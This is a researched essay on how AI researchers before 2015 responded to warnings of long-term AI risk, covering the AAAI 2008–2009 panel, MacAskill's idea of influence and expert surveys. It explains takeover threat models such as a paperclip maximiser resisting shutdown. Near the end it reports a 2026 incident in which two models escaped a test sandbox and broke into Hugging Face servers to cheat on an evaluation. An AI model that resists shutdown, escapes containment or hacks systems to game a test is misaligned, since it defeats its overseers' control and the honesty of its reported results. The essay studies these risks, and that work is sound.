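# Mainstream AI research's dismissal of long-term risk before 2015: a cheap chance to influence the field, or a failure to persuade experts?

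## What the dispute is about

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than today's escapes human control or causes a catastrophe for humanity. Before 2015 most AI researchers regarded it as science fiction, or as a problem too distant to plan for. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, convened a panel on such worries in 2008–2009, and some academics took them seriously, but only a handful of small organisations made the risk their main work. People disagree about what that neglect meant. It may have allowed a little money and effort to have an unusually large effect, or it may be evidence that experts heard the case and did not find it convincing.

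The question matters beyond history because people who worry about a new danger often find at first that qualified scientists do not share their worry. In *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the research project AI Impacts looked for past efforts to address novel risks that highly credentialed scientists were largely unconcerned about. It wanted to learn how likely current work on AI risk is to succeed.

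### AI research around 2008

The founders of AI, who met at a summer workshop in 1956, wanted machines with the general powers of the human mind. By 2008 most of their successors each worked on one narrow task, such as recognising speech, filtering spam or steering a car. Their methods were usually statistical, with programs estimating probabilities from large collections of examples instead of following rules written by the researcher. In October 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert, and the New York Times article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005) attributed the success largely to this move away from logic and rules.

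Machine translation shows how far the new methods were from anything like human thought. Brian Hayes's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) gives a simplified version of the procedure. The program takes each word of a French sentence and finds every sentence containing that word in a large collection of French texts with English versions. It then lists the English words that appear unusually often in the matching sentences and arranges the most likely ones in the order most probable in English text. It never consults a grammar or a dictionary definition.

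Research on games had also become narrower. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program in the 1950s partly to find out how learning works. Chinook, which became champion in 1994, looked at least 19 turns ahead and used a table of some 444 billion endgame positions. It could only play checkers, and it was not an obvious step towards a machine that could run a company or deceive its makers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, complained in the 1990s that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

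Researchers also remembered that the field had promised more before and failed to deliver. In the 1960s another founder, Herbert Simon, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. In December 2009, about two decades after that deadline, MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence* reported that, to many researchers, the field seemed to have spent much of its life "wandering in the wilderness".

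Earlier failures had cost the field money. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for academic translation projects. The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. A commercial boom followed in the 1980s, based on "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written knowledge to one narrow job. By 1988 the industry was worth billions of dollars, but many of its companies failed soon afterwards. Researchers call such slumps "AI winters", a term that first appeared at a 1984 AAAI meeting.

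Some researchers still pursued the old ambition. The MIT News article announced a five-year project to return to the field's basic questions, with an initial $5 million for about two dozen people, and a society of enthusiasts for "artificial general intelligence" held its first conference in 2008. But these efforts were marginal, and a warning about machines that would surpass humanity could easily sound to a mainstream researcher like a repeat of Simon's forecast, with the added claim that such machines would be dangerous.

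### The early risk groups and their argument

The warnings came mainly from two organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival and other large questions about humanity's future.

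Neither began with a finished case. According to the history by Burden and colleagues (2023), *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the Singularity Institute at first meant to build safe advanced AI itself, for the good it could do, and only later turned to the dangers. Yudkowsky has since called most of his own work from before 2002 obsolete. So the argument that an AI researcher might have met in 2008 was young and still changing. In outline it ran as follows:

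1. People may one day build machines that surpass them in nearly every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such machines could design better machines, which could design better ones still.
3. Intelligence does not settle what a machine's goals are, and a very capable machine may have goals that people do not share.
4. People may then find that they can no longer correct or stop it.

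The idea in the second step goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the process an intelligence explosion. Its speed matters to the argument because if machines overtook people slowly, there would be time to notice and fix mistakes. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) describes the version associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a machine might keep improving itself until it surpassed the rest of humanity combined, perhaps within days or weeks.

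The third step rests on Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction and planning. Outsiders find this step the strangest, since people tend to expect a wiser machine to want better things. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Turning the whole Earth into a factory would yield more paperclips, so the machine has a reason to do it. It also has a reason to stop its overseers from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips. A more modest goal does not obviously help. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to use ever more of the world's resources to check.

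The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal. A machine could therefore cause harm without malice or even an unusual goal.

The early risk groups were reasoning about machines that choose whatever action best serves a fixed goal. Nobody had built such a machine, and the translation programs of 2008 did not resemble one. Burden and colleagues note that humans do not obviously behave that way, so a machine could perhaps reach human-level intelligence without doing so either. The risk groups also had no experiment to show to a field that had come to judge ideas by measured performance.

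### Influence and importance

If the argument is sound, the arrival of such machines would be among the most important events in history, but that alone would not make 2008 a good time to spend money on the problem. In his work on whether altruists should spend now or save for later, MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time, or influence per unit of resources, as "how much expected good one can do with the direct expenditure" of one unit of resources then, as opposed to investing it. This differs from a period's total importance, which is how much is at stake, regardless of what one more dollar or hour could change.

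Someone can live at a pivotal moment and have almost no influence, in the sense of being able to turn resources into expected good. MacAskill gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who has the chance to shape the whole human future but no means of knowing it. Likewise, a high risk of extinction that nobody could reduce would not help anyone decide what to do. Influence can also depend on population size. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill observes that the 20th century may have been more important than the 17th, but that an altruist might have had more direct impact in the 17th, when there were a fifth as many people.

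In an invented example, the good at stake in a problem is ten times greater in a later decade than in an early one, but spending on the problem has grown a thousandfold by then. In both decades, a 10% rise in spending would secure another 1% of what is at stake, and smaller rises would secure proportionately less.

| | Good at stake | Existing spending | Share secured by another $100,000 | Expected good |
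|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early decade | 1,000 units | $1 million | 1% | 10 units |
| Later decade | 10,000 units | $1 billion | 0.001% | 0.1 units |

The later decade is ten times as important, but the extra $100,000 does only a hundredth as much good there as in the early decade. Suppose instead that nobody in the early decade knows what work would help, so the same money secures only 0.0001% of the stake. It then does 0.001 units of good, a hundredth of what it would do in the later decade, even though the early decade is as neglected as before.

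### Three conditions for cheap influence

The example can be written as a formula. Let R be the resources already at work on a problem and S the good at stake. Let T be the share of the problem that extra resources solve, relative to a given percentage rise in R, and D the fraction of that effect that survives until it matters. The expected good from one more dollar is then roughly

S × T × D ÷ R.

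The table set D to 1, which assumes that everything lasts. That is a large assumption for early work on a distant risk. No superhuman machine existed in 2008, so a dollar spent then could not make one safer. It could pay for an idea, a research result or a change in some researcher's opinion, but these do good only if they still make a difference when capable machines arrive. If AI researchers were going to reach the same view on their own in 2015, early persuasion would have given the field a head start of only a few years.

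Leaving aside the stakes, S, a period offers a cheap chance to influence a field when three conditions hold: few resources are at work, extra effort moves the field, and the effect lasts until it matters. Because the terms multiply, success on one cannot make up for a complete failure on another. The record before 2015 has to be judged against these conditions. Anyone who thinks the core argument is simply wrong will put S near zero, and influencing the field is then not worth even a small effort.

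Neglect of long-term risk doesn't by itself show that the field was easy to influence, and MacAskill gives reasons on both sides. He argues that because most people care mainly about the near term, projects that pay off only in the distant future should be the most neglected in a stable world, leaving easy gains for patient people. But rapid technological change, he says, makes reliable long-term planning difficult or impossible. On AI in particular, he writes that there was little anyone could do "decades ago", when comparing the present with 1920 and 1970. It is less clear whether this applies to the years from 2000 to 2014, because by then people had identified the risk and begun to work on it.

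Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds two difficulties in MacAskill's definition that are relevant here. One is that it doesn't clearly separate spending from investing. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment but seems to count shaping the values of an age as direct influence, and Mogensen finds no principle that separates the two. The early risk groups both recruited supporters and tried to change researchers' minds, so a strict reading would leave half their work unclassified. It seems better to count all of it as spending and ask what it had changed by the time it mattered.

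The other difficulty is hindsight. MacAskill holds that people in the past had less influence because they knew less, but he also says that the probabilities in "expected good" are our own. Mogensen suggests resolving this by asking what people at the time would have chosen, given their beliefs, if they had set out to do the most good, and then valuing that choice by present knowledge. In 2008, deep learning, the neural-network method that took over the field after 2012, was not yet the obvious route to advanced AI. A donor in 2008 should therefore get credit only for work that a well-informed donor at the time would have backed, not for the research on deep learning's safety that someone with today's knowledge would have funded.

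### Two readings of the neglect

On one reading, the neglect was an opportunity. Mainstream researchers were indifferent to long-term AI risk and hardly anyone was spending money or time on it, so a small group could work out the basic ideas, win over a few well-placed people and shape how the field later approached the problem.

On the other reading, the neglect was closer to a deliberate rejection. Researchers who knew the technology considered the early arguments and found them speculative and remote from any working system. Their views shifted only when AI began to advance quickly, so more money for the same arguments in 2008 would have achieved little.

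Both readings are compatible with a small R. They differ on T (whether the early effort influenced AI researchers at all) and D (whether anything it achieved still made a difference once the field had begun to change for other reasons).

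## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

AAAI's Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures is the clearest case before 2015 of leading AI researchers formally examining the fear that machines might escape human control. If experts heard the early arguments and rejected them, the panel's work is the first place to look for that rejection and the reasons for it.

### Why AAAI convened it

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel in 2008, while he was president of AAAI, in response to popular excitement about a coming "singularity". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had popularised the term for the moment when people create machines smarter than themselves and change becomes so rapid that the human era ends. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil predicted that it would bring great gains in wealth and lifespan, while other people expected disaster. Horvitz told John Markoff,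 who covered the panel for the New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that technologists' ideas had begun to resemble the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will suddenly ascend to heaven. He thought AAAI would have to make "some sort of statement or assessment" sooner or later.

Under the terms of reference, which AAAI still has on its website, the panel's members were to consider what AI might achieve and when, including computers that match or surpass human abilities. They were to review and respond to concerns about loss of control, and to separate the myths in public anxieties from the "potential realities". They were also to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain autonomous systems. The terms mention Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and the Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's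 stories, which forbid robots to harm people.

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nearly all 25 members were prominent computer scientists. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrew Ng, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built one of the five driverless vehicles that finished the Nevada course in 2005.

They began in mid-2008 by phone and email, in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of progress, public concerns and control, which dealt with long-term AI risk. Milind Tambe's subgroup took potentially disruptive advances, and David Waltz's took ethics and law. The members then met for a weekend at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009 and names 19 people in its photograph of those attending. (Markoff gave the date as 25 February, which was a Wednesday.)

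### The interim report

The panel's main published document is *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report that its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, released in August 2009. It discusses long-term risk only briefly. McAllester's subgroup started from what the public, novelists and futurists expected of AI, which was usually either utopia or catastrophe. The chairs observed that both expectations often rested on the idea that people would lose control of the machines they had made. The subgroup thought this preoccupation led people to overlook the many nearer opportunities and problems.

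The panellists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on rules for autonomous systems, some of which resembled a formal version of Asimov's laws. They were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control.

The subgroup also suggested that scientists tell people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why researchers felt comfortable, and redirect attention to the benefits of AI and to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

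The panellists still broadly agreed that research into understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave was valuable, as a way to reduce surprises. Testing a program shows only how it behaves in the cases somebody tried, whereas verification aims at a guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that covers every case. Verification might show, for example, that the software running a chemical plant will never open two particular valves at once. Such guarantees would help people keep control of a machine whether or not they expected an intelligence explosion.

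Some panellists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it could take, which could differ greatly in speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the first machine able to design a better one takes two years to do it. If each successor needs half as long as the one before, any number of generations will take less than four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + …). If every generation takes two years, ten generations take twenty years. If each design is harder and takes longer than the last, progress slows down. Horvitz and Selman expected technical work on such variants to clarify how likely and how dangerous each one was.

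This fits awkwardly with the advice on publicity, because the subgroup wanted to reassure the public about an event that some panellists thought nobody had yet defined well enough. The two positions are consistent, since panellists could still doubt that any version of the event would happen soon. If so, the panel's confidence probably came less from analysing the idea than from seeing how slowly its members' own systems improved.

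### The comparison with 1975

The choice of Asilomar recalled a famous 1975 meeting there, where more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers discussed recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the experiments could resume.

Horvitz and Selman hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975, but otherwise they thought the two efforts shared only the general aim of social responsibility. The biologists had faced an urgent problem because a quick series of discoveries had just enabled them to alter genes. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs did think some things were speeding up, as companies put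 more AI into use, people relied more on automation, and ready-made toolkits brought advanced methods to developers outside research. Some panellists also believed that non-experts felt an urgency about AI that the experts did not share.

Slow progress is a good reason to think that a danger is distant, but it has no bearing on whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Anyone urging early action on AI would also have faced a practical difficulty. The biologists of 1975 knew which experiments to stop, but in 2009 no AI project was an obvious candidate for a pause, so even a researcher who fully accepted the warning might not have known what to do about it.

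### Misuse, privacy and law

The panel was more willing to act on near-term dangers. It wanted more work on AI methods that protect personal information while letting companies tailor their services. It also wanted machines that work better with people, hand control back to them smoothly, and can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties.

The panel's main worry about misuse was that criminals or hostile governments would build learning and reasoning into malicious software. Such software might secretly study a person for a long time before doing something harmful. In the New Scientist article *Smart machines*, Campbell (2009) gives the panel's example of a smartphone virus that monitors messages, email, voice and bank details and then impersonates the owner with little human guidance. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but they recommended research on security, cryptography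 and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

The panel was willing to recommend preparing for a danger before any incident had occurred. Criminal software differed from loss of control in that the panellists could imagine building it. Mitchell argued that if researchers could do it, criminals could too. Nobody on the panel could have said that researchers were able to build a machine that improves itself until it surpasses humanity.

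Waltz's subgroup considered systems that might one day make, or advise on, decisions about medical treatment or weapons targeting. It discussed who would be liable when such a system caused serious unforeseen harm, and how people would respond to machines that display feelings they do not have. Horvitz had already built one such program, which asked patients about their symptoms and offered sympathy. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. The subgroup wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to join in further research.

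### The briefing and the newspapers

The panel presented its findings on 15 July 2009, before the interim report came out, in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the notice for the session, lists six speakers besides the two chairs, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose subgroup had handled long-term risk.

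Campbell's account of the conference includes timing estimates and a reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, neither of which appears in the interim report. The panellists all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ran from 20 years to 1,000. Most accepted that an intelligence explosion was theoretically possible but did not expect one in the foreseeable future, because no existing project looked likely to lead to systems that could improve themselves. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University added that most research of the time was aimed at "idiot-savants", systems good at one narrow task, and said that "perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries".

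The body of Markoff's story, which appeared ten days after the briefing, agrees fairly well with the interim report, although its headline, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, suggests the opposite. The story opens with researchers "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI debating limits on work that might lead to loss of control. Markoff later reports that they generally discounted the possibility of "highly centralized superintelligences" and thought that the murderous computer of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* was a long way off. They were alarmed by the prospect of robots that kill without human command, criminals with AI tools and the loss of jobs.

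Mitchell is the only panellist in the story who describes changing his mind. He said he had gone to Asilomar very optimistic about AI and thinking that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who feared the new technologies, were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out more. But the only issue he named was the amount of data that companies and others were collecting about people's private lives, so his account isn't clear evidence that he had come to worry about long-term risk.

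One blogger's reaction shows how much people's impression of the panel depended on which account they read. In *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), the blogger first concluded from Markoff's story that the conference did not sound "terribly interesting", because the scientists seemed to have kept to near-term issues. Two weeks later, the blogger found the terms of reference on AAAI's website and was impressed by how seriously the panel was taking the subject.

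### A final report that never appeared

The panel almost certainly never produced a final report. Markoff wrote in July 2009 that a report on the meeting would come out later that year. In August the chairs called their own report interim and noted that the panel had not yet issued the final one. Springer reprinted the chairs' report in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), and the abstract still described the final report as unissued. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel links to the chairs' report and the slides from the IJCAI briefing, but to no later report.

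The reprint came with two short commentaries. Itamar Arel thought that the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough had narrowed the report's view of what AI could become. He argued that a breakthrough might well come fairly soon, perhaps from methods inspired by the brain, such as "deep machine learning". He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and ask how long people would be able to control them. He warned that dismissing the possibility might turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

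Vinge, whose writings had helped prompt the study, was much more content. He especially agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome. He also didn't think the singularity needed anyone to "cry in the wilderness", since he expected more and more people to join the work, mostly for happy reasons.

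*AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) made a different complaint about the advice on publicity. Bill Hibbard accepted that people might not have to fear losing control of machines. But he expected machines much more intelligent than humans within the lifetimes of children already born. He feared that these machines would serve their owners at everyone else's expense, through mass unemployment, invasions of privacy and robot armies under dictators. He wanted a public debate that did not start with assurances that there was nothing to worry about.

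The people most committed to the early risk groups' argument were slow to notice the report. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky had founded, came across it only in 2010, through a link on another site. One was surprised that the forum had missed it and could find nothing the panel had published to justify its position.

Another reader later wrote to McAllester to ask whether anyone had made progress in explaining why the scientists were comfortable. McAllester replied that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen," he added. So the chair of the sceptical subgroup took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously and hoped for one. Horvitz was not wholly sceptical either. In an interview he likened the idea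 that a virtual receptionist could lead to a machine that takes over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but when asked whether the singularity was ridiculous, he said he had "mixed feelings".

### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz concluded that the panel had raised more questions than a single study could easily settle. In early 2014 he gave Stanford University a proposal for a century-long programme to revisit them, and Stanford accepted that June. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, has a standing committee that recruits a new panel of experts every five years.

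Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the memo that framed the project, suggests 18 topics, including loss of control. He describes the speculation that superintelligent machines might one day, after developing either slowly or quickly, act against human wishes and threaten humanity. He asks: "Are such dystopic outcomes possible? If so, how might these situations arise?" He also asks what people could do in advance to make them less likely. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he writes. Research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or it might guide efforts to prevent them.

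In 2009 McAllester's subgroup wanted scientists to explain that the radical outcomes were unlikely. Five years later Horvitz treated this as an open research question. But in the same memo he also predicted that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced, and he warned that premature fear might slow or stop valuable research.

Horvitz also later described the panel differently. His 2016 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list "differences" over concerns about superintelligence first among the panel's long-term findings, whereas the interim report had recorded overall scepticism. McAllester's email partly supports the later wording. But Horvitz prepared the slides after opinion in the field had shifted, and he may have remembered the panel as more divided than it was. The slides also mention guidelines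 for research and the "relevance of containment". Neither appears among the interim report's conclusions, although Horvitz had told Markoff in 2009 that some research might need a high-security laboratory.

AI100 carried on the panel's work with many of the same people. Four of the seven members of its first standing committee had sat on the AAAI panel, as had five of the 17 people who wrote its first report. In that report, which appeared in 2016 and looked ahead to 2030, the 17 found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Their reason, much like the one Campbell had reported in 2009, was that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own or was likely to do so soon.

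Sheila McIlraith, another of the 2009 panellists, now chairs the standing committee, according to AI100. The study's third report came out on 10 November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the report's main conclusions that risks people once saw as pure science fiction are now emerging. Infobae's article on the report, *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), recounts an incident that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026. Without being told to, two of the company's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The 2009 panel's proposed research on verification would have aimed to prevent this kind of surprise, although the incident was not the large-scale loss of control that the panel had doubted.

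### What the panel can show

The early risk groups did not put their case to the panel, and nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI was a member. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, found it "interesting" that the machine ethics community, which studies how to build moral judgement into machines, had no one at the event either. Selman recalled in later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panellists had thought them too alarmist.

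It is also unclear which warnings the panel members had read. Horvitz and Selman do not list the writings the panel reviewed. The terms of reference and the interim report together name Good, Vinge, Asimov and Kurzweil, but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro. Some members may have known the work of these last three, but neither document contains a reply to it.

The panel answered only part of the early risk groups' four-step argument. The panellists accepted the first step, that people may one day build machines with human-level abilities or better, at least in principle. They doubted the second, the intelligence explosion, because no current project seemed to lead there. The interim report does not address the third, that a very capable machine may have goals people do not share. It records doubt about the fourth, loss of control, without giving a reason. Perhaps the panellists thought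 that the last two steps could wait if the second was remote. That would have been sensible for a weekend meeting, but it would mean that they had put off the central part of the argument without refuting it.

This weakens the panel as evidence that experts heard the case and were not persuaded. But the panel is not evidence of simple neglect either, because two dozen leading researchers gave the subject some attention over most of a year and saw no reason for alarm. To influence them, a group would have had to change their views on how soon such machines might come, and the panellists were far from agreeing on that. The timing mattered because work done in 2009 had a fair chance of being useful to people building such a machine 20 years later, but almost no chance if the machine was 1,000 years away.

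## What AI researchers believed, and their reasons

The AAAI panel's chairs summarised the mood of a hand-picked group without saying how many members held each view. Between 1972 and 2013, several people polled or interviewed a wider range of AI researchers and found more disagreement than the panel's interim report suggests. Most of their questions were about when machines would match people, and only some were about whether the outcome would be good or bad.

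### Polls from 1972 to 2011

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible. Most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming.

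That is a surprising amount of concern, given that no machine at the time was close to being able to take over. But "ultimate" could mean any time, so a respondent could call the risk substantial and still leave it to a later generation. Few of Michie's respondents expected such machines soon. When he asked how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at adult human level, 1% chose 10 years, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. The remaining 38% presumably gave no estimate.

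In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. The participants included all the surviving members of that workshop, many prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. They voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 (41%) chose "never" and another 50 chose more than 50 years. Only nine expected it within 25 years.

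The wording probably accounts for some of the "never" votes. "Every other aspect" of human intelligence is a demanding standard, and a machine could be dangerous without meeting it. The organisers also asked that day when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and only 14% of 110 voters answered "never". None of the three results that Müller and Bostrom published from the meeting is about risk.

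Enthusiasts gave earlier dates. Seth Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The respondents gave even odds to each of three milestones: a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing for a person in conversation (the Turing test) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 replies at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, a response rate of 41%. The median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2050. Both samples are small, and people who attend such conferences already take the subject seriously.

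### The survey of 2012–2013

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, also at FHI, then sought a larger and more varied sample. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they approached about 550 people in four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose participants were often critical of large claims about progress. The second had attended a pair of AGI meetings in Oxford in December 2012. The third were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth were the 100 living AI authors with the most citations in a Microsoft database.

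Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

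| Group | Replies | Median years for 10% / 50% / 90% chance of HLMI | Good or extremely good | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 41% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 53% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 61% | 13% | 6% |
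| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 60% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 52% | 13% | 18% |

The last three columns are mean probabilities. They leave out the "more or less neutral" option, which took up most of the remainder.

The most-cited authors are the best guide to mainstream opinion. About half of those who replied saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024, then 11 years away. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within 30 years. The AGI group's medians were 15% and 90%. That group also put just over half its probability on the two extreme outcomes, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors.

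Two thirds of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, so the overall 18% for existential catastrophe is a poor guide to the field. A 2016 survey was later welcomed on the blog Slate Star Codex partly because it didn't oversample "experts at weird futurist conferences". The figure for the most-cited group is also uncertain, because 71 of the 100 did not reply. If all 71 had answered zero, the group's mean for existential catastrophe would have been a little over 2% instead of 8%.

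The survey invitation may have put off some sceptics. Müller and Bostrom kept words such as "singularity" out of their questions to avoid associating themselves with a viewpoint, but in their letter they told the most-cited authors that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and thought talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI".

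To check whether non-respondents were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from two of the groups and sent personal emails urging them to respond. Three did, including two most-cited authors, who both expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than their group's average. The check gave no sign that the majority who hadn't responded expected later dates, but three people are too few to settle the question, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their dates, not their views on risk.

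The question about outcomes also required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, so someone who thought it was three centuries away could still give catastrophe an 8% chance. If a respondent saw a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and an 8% chance of catastrophe if it came, the chance that HLMI would arrive by 2050 and lead to catastrophe would be about 4%, provided the danger didn't depend on the date. Respondents could also choose "extremely bad" for reasons other than loss of control, such as a fear that governments would fight a final war with intelligent weapons.

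Finally, the mean could be 8% even if most respondents answered near zero. If all 29 of the most-cited authors had answered 8%, they would share a moderate worry. But the mean would be the same if 25 of them had answered 1% and the other four about 52%, in which case most would see almost no danger and a few would be very alarmed. Müller and Bostrom reported medians for their other forecasts but only means for this one.

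### Kruel's interviews

Interviews are harder to quantify, but they record some of the researchers' reasoning. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who was critical of some of the forum's ideas, began emailing researchers to learn how they perceived the risks of AI and to make more of them aware of the subject. AI Impacts counted 37 interviewees in *Kruel AI Interviews* and thought the series probably ended in 2012, but Gyrodiot (2020) dates its end to 2013 in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*.

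Kruel had no formal sampling method. He wrote to people with many citations or a good reputation, and to anyone others suggested. When he published *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), most of the experts he had written to had not replied. Twenty interviewees eventually gave all three dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. The 10% and 90% dates are close to those the most-cited authors gave, but the 50% date is 15 years earlier, perhaps because many of the interviewees were AGI researchers. AI Impacts classed ten of the 27 interviewees with usable predictions as AGI researchers.

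Kruel also asked how likely it was that badly done AI, meaning AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe, would cause human extinction. AI Impacts concluded that most respondents found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, who had long studied how machines represent knowledge, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Littman, who studied how machines learn from rewards, wrote "epsilon", a mathematical term for an arbitrarily small quantity. Tim Finin of the University of Maryland gave 0.001, and Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the field's early researchers, gave 0.01% for the current century.

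A few interviewees were at the other extreme. Michael Dyer, who worked on language understanding, wrote that "loss of human dominance is a foregone conclusion", and that people would avoid extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, put the chance of eventual extinction at 95%. He thought it natural for artificial minds to replace human ones in the long run, although he felt people were safe from an AI takeover this century.

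Kruel's wording affected the answers he got. At first he asked whether it was important to make AI "provably friendly" before trying to build general AI, and several researchers objected mainly to the idea of a proof. Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis replied that proofs occur only in mathematics. Littman answered no because he thought it was impossible, given that even humans are not provably friendly to one another. Anyone who only counted the negative answers would mistake these objections for indifference to safety. Kruel explains in *Interview series on risks from AI* that he twice asked LessWrong readers to help refine the questions and changed them both times. When he asked instead how important it was to research the risks, Kevin Korb of Monash University called it "the key issue in the ethics of AI".

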